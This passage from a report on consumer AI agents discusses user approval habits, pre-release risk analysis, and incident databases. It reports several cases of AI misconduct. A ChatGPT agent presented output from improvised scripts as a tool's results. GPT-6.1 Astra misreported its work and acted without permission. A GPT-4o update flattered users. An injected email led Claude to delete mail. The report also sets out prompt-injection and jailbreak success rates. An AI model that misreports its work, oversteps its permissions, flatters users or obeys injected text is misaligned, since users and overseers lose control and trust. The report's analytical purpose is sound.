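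The survey does show that many specialists are worried about AI in general, though they may be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good records do. The five-year predictions run to 2030, so nobody can check them yet. The high rating for competition is consistent with what the IBM developers said about deadlines, although the experts were thinking of races between AI companies or states.

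### How often users approve and interrupt

Few users write down how much harm they expect from an agent, but the way they supervise it gives some indication. Most published records of this supervision concern programmers. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code originally asked permission before doing either. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default on several plans with an automatic check that blocks actions it classes as risky.

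Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

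Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often. People with about ten sessions stopped the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures differently, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

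More interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

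Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. About 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, though most irreversible actions, such as sending an ordinary email, do no harm. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and it warns that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

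### Complacency or justified trust

These records could mean that users are growing complacent because nothing has gone wrong yet, like the students who pressed buttons and rarely saw the large loss. They could also mean that users have learned when the agent needs watching.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request with perfect care will still approve 99.9 per cent of them, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether users are checking requests carefully. A better test is whether people notice a request that they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more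 requests.

Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were on average four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, but after 50 requests the difference had almost disappeared. This is the strongest evidence for complacency, or at least for fatigue, but it is far from conclusive. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own files, so a mistake would have done them no harm. Anthropic does not say how the research company chose when to insert the command, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check.

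Other records suggest that some trust is justified. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each message from users who seemed to be novices at their task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for experts. Anthropic could verify success, for example because the software passed its tests, in 15 per cent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level and above. The users who delegated most per message also did well, and experts were better than novices at rescuing sessions that ran into trouble.

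However, that study measured users' knowledge of the task, and a person can use an agent 750 times without learning much about the task itself. Claude also rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Nor does success show that a session was safe. The agent in the plumber case did book the plumber, and an agent can leak a password while completing its task.

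Users pay attention to some requests. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They presumably rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, a plan describes what will happen in terms a user can judge, while a permission request may show only a line of code.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. A request to pay a plumber £400 looks like what the woman with the leaking tap wanted, and nothing in it would tell her that the demand for full payment in advance came from hidden text. She could read it carefully and still approve it, which would be neither complacency nor justified trust.

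Some users may approve everything because checking isn't worth the trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent requests was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. If people who have already seen 50 requests catch only 5 per cent of dangerous commands, switching the requests off adds little risk and saves a lot of clicking. A user who does so may expect plenty of harm and have accepted it.

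Reports of actual damage loosely link these habits to outcomes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled people's files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the action would do; a few cases involved both. The 80 cases are 28 per cent of the reports, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that begin with permission requests switched off. The reports and the sessions may cover different products and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign that automatic approval is overrepresented among the failures.

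To separate complacency from justified trust, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in people's normal work, with prior consent, and record how many each person caught in the first week and in the sixth month. Complacent users would catch fewer over time, while users whose trust was justified would keep catching them in risky work and relax mainly where mistakes were easy to undo, such as in a spare copy of a project. The researchers would also need to compare the rate of serious harm per task with and without manual approval, for tasks of similar difficulty.

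Another useful test would be how users respond when the agent changes. If their trust follows its reliability, they should supervise it more closely after an update makes it worse or after they connect it to a bank account, and less closely after a real improvement. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. This is weak evidence that users' trust depended on more than the agent's reliability. But users may have been gradually learning what the existing models could do, and the product itself was improving throughout.

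Programmers are also a special case. They can test a program by running it, and they often keep earlier versions of their files, whereas the woman with the leaking tap can't test or undo an email that has already gone out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) deals with people more like her, who have no professional software background. It compares approval of each action and automatic review with plain-language rules that users set in advance about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. It measures, among other things, how often each arrangement stops an agent from overreaching and how much of the user's time it takes, which is better evidence about supervision than an approval rate.

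## What companies analyse before they release an agent

If users often approve dangerous actions without noticing the danger, their safety depends heavily on what the developer found and fixed before release. The best-documented launches follow roughly the same order. The developer lists the risks, asks people to attack the product, runs automated tests, and decides whether the results are good enough. It then releases the product in stages and monitors how it behaves.

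Two consumer products illustrate these steps. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses websites, runs code and can read a user's email and files. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that clicks and types in the user's own browser, where they are already logged in to various accounts. Anthropic released it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 as Claude for Chrome, and opened it to every paid plan in 2026.

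### Listing the risks

Some developers release a product with a system card, a document that reports the product's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists three main risks specific to the agent. An attacker could use prompt injection to steal data, trigger unwanted actions or corrupt an answer. The agent could make a mistake, such as buying the wrong product or typing private information into an online form. A user could ask the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a stranger's personal details.

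OpenAI added safeguards against these risks. The agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, it pauses if the user stops watching. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so an attacker could not steal its contents, and restricted what the agent could download while running code. It said it might revisit several of these restrictions after launch.

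Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* warned that injected instructions could make the agent delete files, steal data or make payments. The company blocked the extension from financial sites and advised testers not to use it on sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information.

Both developers had therefore foreseen the attack in the plumber case, but it is less clear that they had thought of the neighbour. OpenAI described the private data at risk as data about the user, and considered other people's privacy mainly where a user sets out to invade it. Neither description covers the neighbour, whose messages were in someone else's mailbox. The IBM interviews suggest that product teams think first of their customers, so their lists of harms may leave out other people.

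### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people try to make a product cause harm. OpenAI had people red-team ChatGPT agent in two areas, biological weapons and prompt injection, and reported far more about the weapons. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, general methods for defeating the biological safeguards, and OpenAI patched them all. According to OpenAI, this testing and patching began in May 2025 and continued through the agent's release, with meetings about once a week.

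On prompt injection, OpenAI said only that several security organisations had tested the agent alongside its own staff. It withheld details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers. This is reasonable, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

Anthropic says in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) that human testers consistently outperform automated systems at finding attacks that take imagination. One attack on an early version of its Chrome extension used an email that appeared to come from the user's employer. The email asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted them.

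Red-teamers mostly find the kinds of harm they are looking for, but sometimes come across others. While testing whether ChatGPT agent could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists from SecureBio asked it to use a protein-design tool. The agent could not install the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. An agent that misreports its work could seriously damage a consumer's affairs, yet OpenAI did not include this among the agent's specific risks. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, also criticised OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Fourteen months later, OpenAI shelved another model, partly because of misreporting.

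### What prompt-injection tests measure

Automated tests repeat known attacks many times and measure how often the attacks succeed. The rates below come from the two 2025 documents described above and from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the 2026 launch.

| Product | Attacks in the test | Success rate before added safeguards | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
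| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Theft of data already in the conversation | 22% | Not published |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 33% | Not published |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Four types of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% |
| Claude in Chrome, 2026, with the Opus 5 model | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 3.8% | 0% |
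| Older Opus 4.5 model with the best safeguards of November 2025 | The same stronger attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |

ChatGPT agent did better against simpler attacks, ignoring 95 per cent of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser. But the two kinds of data theft succeeded slightly more often than they had against the best version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, where the rates were 20 and 25 per cent. OpenAI pointed out that these tests covered only the model, without the product's other defences. It published no rate for the complete product, so readers cannot tell how much those defences reduced the 33 per cent rate.

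One of those defences is asking the user for confirmation. In tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. These are strong results, although users may still approve a bad request. OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight tests, but one that failed 31 per cent of the time would still pass all eight about one time in twenty.

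Success rates also depend on which attacks the developer chooses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 per cent for attacks on the extension. The simulated attacker had 100 attempts in each test setting and combined techniques known to work. By the 2026 launch, the company had collected stronger attacks, which succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time against the November model and safeguards. The tests also differed in other ways, including how much the model reasoned before acting, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, weaker attacks probably explain much of the low rate in November.

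The 2026 results need the same caution. Anthropic reported that 0.3 per cent of attacks still succeeded against another of its models, Fable 5, all in scenarios it classed as low severity. Anthropic's guidance gives a rate below 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.8, but on a test that combines known techniques. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks typed directly into a chat but did less well when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they usually reach an agent.

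Each of these figures assumes that somebody is attacking, so none of them is the chance that an ordinary task will go wrong. If one task in 100,000 involved a hostile page, a success rate of 11.2 per cent would mean about one successful attack in 900,000 tasks. Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate", and he has a point when an attacker has singled somebody out, because ten different emails, each with that chance of success, would give the attacker about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can measure the success rate before release, but not the number of attacks, which depends on what criminals do afterwards.

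### Deciding whether the results are good enough

OpenAI sets its written thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe harms. For ChatGPT agent, the company assessed the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to improve AI systems. It placed the agent in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, which required extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

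In one experiment, people without a background in biology answered questions about making dangerous biological agents. Those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5 per cent on questions about abrin, a poison, and those without any AI model averaged 44.7 per cent. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9 and 37.8 per cent respectively. The experiment could detect only a large effect, and it found none. OpenAI may therefore have overestimated this danger, but if so, it did so deliberately, as a precaution against catastrophe.

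The card contains no comparable threshold for prompt injection or harmful mistakes. It shows that a third of one kind of attack got past the model, but not what rate would have stopped the launch. When Anthropic began its pilot, it said that it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. In November it opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan, while acknowledging that a 1 per cent rate "still represents meaningful risk". It had therefore accepted the risk of any resulting harm. A threshold fixed in advance would have shown whether the company had met its own standard or adjusted it to suit the results.

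OpenAI also acknowledged that people might discover new universal attacks on the biological safeguards after release, and that forbidden information might briefly appear in the agent's visible working even when the safeguards blocked the final answer. It judged both risks sufficiently small. It gave no similar estimate of the remaining risk from prompt injection.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

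OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of its bad decision to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It was a chatbot, so the case concerns harmful advice rather than harmful actions by an agent, but the update went through the same kind of review as an agent would.

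OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. Within two days it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version.

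The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because trials of this kind used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also started using those ratings to train the model, which probably made the flattery worse. A larger trial with the same measures would have reduced random error but not the bias towards flattery.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. To that extent the company had deprioritised the harm, but it had also under-anticipated it, because nobody had estimated how flattering this update would be or how much people now relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and user trials ahead of the expert testers' concerns. He may be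 right, but his view could reflect hindsight bias, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

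GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement in other ways. It was better at finishing difficult tasks without help and gave up less readily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A booking agent has to keep trying after the first error message to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may try things its user would have forbidden.

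The decision is consistent with the promise of 2025, but one decision is not enough to show that the new rule works. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and had more reason than usual to be cautious. Nobody can know whether releasing the model would have caused serious harm, or whether users lost a better product for no good reason. A successful decision to hold a product back usually leaves no evidence outside the company, unlike the release of the flattering update, which led to complaints, a reversal and a public explanation.

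### Staged release and who bears the cost

Some harms may be impossible to find in a laboratory. Anthropic argued that its tests could not reproduce all the requests people make, the sites they visit and the forms that malicious content takes. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the flattering update. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a product, learns from its use and improves it. Supporters can point out that a mistake among 1,000 volunteers does much less damage than the same mistake among millions of people. Anthropic added that other companies were already releasing browser agents, which made it more urgent to learn how to protect such agents.

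Its pilot followed this reasoning quite closely. The testers volunteered, and the company told them the risks and asked people with sensitive or safety-critical setups not to apply. Because of these precautions, the company would learn little about how the extension behaved on financial sites or with users who ignored the warnings. Criminals also had little reason to design an attack for 1,000 people.

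A pilot can reveal common problems, such as confusing permission requests, much more easily than rare thefts. It can also show what people use the product for, which developers may guess wrongly. But as the flattering update shows, a pilot that measures only whether people like a product will miss harms that they enjoy.

Critics object that users and bystanders suffer the harms from which developers learn. The testers accepted a risk to their own mailboxes, but the people who had written to them did not. If the neighbour's messages leaked, the developer would learn how to prevent another leak, but the neighbour would lose his privacy and get nothing in return. Ordinary ChatGPT users did not volunteer to help OpenAI discover that the model flattered them, either.

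This objection is strongest when the harm is irreversible or falls on outsiders, and much weaker when a user can easily undo a mistake. A developer can therefore let an early version draft emails but not send them. Waiting also has drawbacks, since people go without a useful product and may turn to one from a less careful rival. Even so, learning from users justifies a wider release only if the developer has acted on what it learned from the smaller one.

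Wider access can increase the total harm even as the product improves. If the success rate of attacks fell from 11.2 to 0.3 per cent, the harm from a given number of attacks would fall by a factor of about 37. But if the number of users grew from 1,000 to a million and each met as many attacks as before, there would be 1,000 times as many attacks and about 27 times as much harm. At the 2026 launch, Anthropic also set the extension to approve by default any action that an automatic check judged safe. Its tests included that check, so the company had better evidence for relaxing supervision than a clean record alone. But the new setting gives users fewer chances to catch whatever the tests missed.

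### Monitoring after release

Testing continues after launch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated system that searches for new attacks on the company's browser agent, so that OpenAI can block them before criminals use them. OpenAI has also published a 2025 attack, reported by external researchers, that caused ChatGPT to send an employee's details to an outside address. In tests where the user asked for in-depth research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

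Monitoring is best at finding harms that are frequent or that someone notices. OpenAI's staff recognised the flattery within days because it affected so many conversations. A single leaked mailbox is much easier to miss. Monitoring also comes too late for the first victim of an irreversible harm, although it can protect other people later.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

Most developers publish much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for businesses. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed internal safety results for five of the 30, and the index found no information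 about outside testing for 23. For nine agents, developers reported scores on tests of ability, but often didn't report how safe the agents were.

Some of the missing information concerned products that act with very little supervision. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, gave users no easy way to intervene once it had started a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing of it, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection.

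The index cannot show how many companies do no analysis, because some may test thoroughly and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Many developers build on another company's model and may rely on that company's tests, which can miss dangers that arise only when the model has access to an inbox and a bank card. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory.

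Existing legal duties cover only part of the problem. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, including people like the neighbour. The UK has a similar rule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and assess large-scale risks, but that duty applies to the model, not to each agent built on it. The Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. That requirement has not yet taken effect, and it covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so an agent that books plumbers would normally fall outside it. The United States has no general federal duty to assess a consumer agent before release. An American court may ask whether a developer should have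 foreseen a misuse, but only after someone who was harmed sues.

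## Stated risks compared with recorded harms

Four agents with system cards are too few for a statistical comparison between what developers expected and what happened. Model cards, short documents in which developers describe an AI model, its intended uses and its limits, are far more common. Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models, hosts hundreds of thousands of them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks on these cards with the risks that researchers write about and the harms that journalists report. It is probably the most direct comparison of developers' stated risks with recorded harms.

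### The AI Model Risk Catalog

In July 2024 Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Only 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had such a section. In 54,448 of these, the section had no substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the website's template. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, often in text copied from another card. After removing the copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections, from which they catalogued 2,863 distinct risks.

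The study took researchers' concerns from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It took harms from the AI Incident Database, which in January 2025 held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports. The repository's compilers had already sorted its risks into seven categories by hand. Rao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same categories. It sorted each item three times, and they kept a category only if it came up at least twice.

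| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | About 40% together with system failures | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See the row above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
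| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The study's text does not give researchers' separate shares for bias and system failures, but the other five categories total 60 per cent, which leaves about 40 per cent for the two combined.

Bias and system failures made up 81 per cent of developers' mentions of risk but 51 per cent of recorded incidents. The gap between mentions and incidents was widest for malicious use, which developers said little about. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Researchers' mentions matched the incidents much more closely than developers' did on malicious use, but less closely on misinformation.

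Socioeconomic harm's share of the risks researchers named was more than four times its share of the recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They may be right, but one could make the same argument for any fear that has not yet come true, and the incidents are not enough to tell whether researchers foresaw this harm or exaggerated it.

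### What the shares can show

The table shows where attention and recorded harm diverge, but not whether developers expected too little harm in total. Suppose developers had expected 1,000 harms, 4 per cent of them from malicious use, and only 100 occurred, 22 per cent of them from malicious use. Their 4 per cent share for malicious use would look much too low, even though they had expected 40 such harms and only 22 occurred.

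Counting mentions of a risk also doesn't measure how likely developers think it is. A developer who thinks fraud almost certain and one who thinks it barely possible may each write a single sentence about it. The shares the researchers reported also partly reflect how finely each framework divides its subject. A framework that lists unemployment, inequality and low-quality work separately adds three risks to the repository, while one that groups them as economic harm adds one.

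Agreement between the columns can also exaggerate developers' foresight, because the categories are so broad. System failures, for example, include both one developer's warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and an incident in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Nobody could have predicted the incident from the warning. Many other warnings were too vague to test, such as the statement that a model "makes mistakes".

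The cards are an imperfect record of what developers thought. Developers who left the template empty may have foreseen no risks, or may have seen no reason to fill in a form. The usual heading for these sections mentions bias and limitations but not fraud, and this may have influenced what developers wrote. Developers were also paying more attention to malicious use, since its share of the risks they listed had grown fourfold since 2022.

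The people who wrote the cards often did not build the systems in the incidents. Language models make up 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents include car crashes and wrongful arrests. The cards also describe models rather than agents, and most date from before agents were common. Someone writing a card for a language model would have little reason to warn that a plumber's web page might be used to steal a user's email.

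The sorting was also imperfect. In a test on the repository's risks, GPT-4o agreed with the human sorters 83 per cent of the time. It put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere, although Rao and colleagues argue that many of these fitted both categories. If GPT-4o misplaced incidents at the same rate, and seldom made the opposite mistake, its errors would explain more than half of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use. They would explain little of the gap between developers and incidents, because GPT-4o sorted both.

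### How a harm becomes a recorded incident

Members of the public submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that nearly all the reports were in English. The interests of a few volunteers can therefore affect the totals. For example, the database contained seven incidents about police use of one gunshot detector, which the paper suggests may reflect who was submitting reports.

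Journalists favour harms that are sudden, surprising and easy to explain. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, as saying that news coverage captures only a fraction of what people experience. A faked video of a film star makes a much better news story than an agent that overcharges a million customers by a pound each, because the overcharging might involve no event to report.

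This bias could easily explain why malicious use has a larger share of the database than of researchers' risks, but it would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap for developers. If malicious use actually caused 17 per cent of harms, the same as its share of researchers' risks, journalists and volunteers would need to be only 1.4 times as likely to record a malicious harm as any other for it to reach 22 per cent of the database. If it caused 4 per cent, the developers' figure, they would need to be about seven times as likely.

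The result also depends on the period covered and the source of the incidents. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use rose eightfold after 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025, so a later comparison might show an even larger gap for developers. Attacks on AI systems, the category that best fits prompt injection, accounted for 6 per cent of the risks researchers stated and 1 per cent of the incidents in the table. The equivalent share of incidents was 9 per cent in *RiskNet* (2026), a larger collection drawn from news reports. The lower figure could have led a reader in January 2025 to conclude that researchers worried too much about such attacks. Attacks may have become more common, or the two collections may have drawn on different news.

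A count of incidents doesn't measure their severity. The database has one entry for a scam in which criminals posing as Brad Pitt took $850,000 from a French interior decorator, and one for an AI-written comedy that the streaming site Twitch suspended over offensive dialogue. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort the same database, adds severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that the tracker gives each incident 30 ratings, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm of several kinds. The ratings only rank harms, so a harm rated four is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated two. Booth adds that researchers have yet to validate the sorting fully.

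### Harms from use and deployment

If most harms arise from how people use AI and where organisations deploy it, a developer that tests only the model may miss them. Two studies support this view, though neither focuses on consumer agents.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, taken from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, classified the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They recorded each failure that contributed to an incident, so one incident could count more than once.

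Problems with use contributed to 301 incidents, or 60 per cent. Problems with development and testing contributed to 118, design to 112 and release to nine. Malicious use was the most common single cause, at 198 incidents, and often involved deepfakes. In most incidents the victims had not used the AI system, as would be true of the neighbour in the plumber case.

Li and colleagues also had a category for plausible uses that the developer had failed to anticipate, and they applied it to only six incidents. This low count is weak evidence that developers foresee nearly all uses of their products, because the researchers had only public reports, which rarely reveal what a company knew beforehand. Editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to collect developers' official responses since 2023, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the reports tagged as responses did not meet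 the database's own definition. The count of six also excludes any use that a developer had imagined but wrongly thought unlikely.

The second study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,331 incidents that affected children. Two annotators classified each incident independently and then settled their differences. Unlike Li and colleagues, they assigned each incident a single main cause:

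| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

These figures have two weaknesses. Before the annotators discussed a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement about causes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. Also, 1,143 of the incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Li and colleagues had decided not to use that monitor because software compiles it automatically and its definition of an incident is broader.

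The totals also depend on how the researchers distinguished a model's failures from those of its deployment. The most common cause in the child study, with 398 incidents, was the violation of contextual norms, such as a Snapchat chatbot discussing adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues counted this as a deployment failure. Li and colleagues put a narrower category with a similar name under development and testing. Attributing all 398 incidents to the model would raise its share from 15 to 45 per cent, but deployment and misuse would still account for just over half.

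The pattern is different for AI as a whole. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the CSET analysis, classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Errors, malfunctions and biased output contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. The database includes older systems such as facial recognition and driver assistance, which tend to cause harm by making mistakes. A consumer agent usually runs on a generative model, but it also acts in the world, as a car's autopilot does, so it isn't clear which group of incidents is the better guide to its harms.

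Testing an AI system can sometimes reveal a danger even when the cause of the harm is recorded as "use". In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes. Jiao and colleagues recorded this as malicious use, but trying the app on a photograph of a clothed person would have revealed what it could do. Near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues recorded this as a reliability failure, though the harm was so serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Testing the detector's accuracy would have revealed false alarms but not how the police would respond to them.

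Safety tests can also be too short to catch some harms. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if every reply would pass a safety test.

### Records of agents' failures

Researchers have begun to collect failures of agents separately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed since 2022. In 336 of them, an agent built on a generative model had taken an action, and 81 of those, or 24 per cent, led to actual harm. The paper also compares the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which someone tries to attack an agent. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and InjecAgent contains none.

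InjecAgent tests attacks by design, but a developer who relied mainly on such tests could miss the dangers of ordinary mistakes. Most of the rates OpenAI and Anthropic published for their browser agents also concerned attacks. OpenAI had nevertheless listed mistakes among its agent's main risks, so the 92 failures do not show that developers had failed to foresee mistakes.

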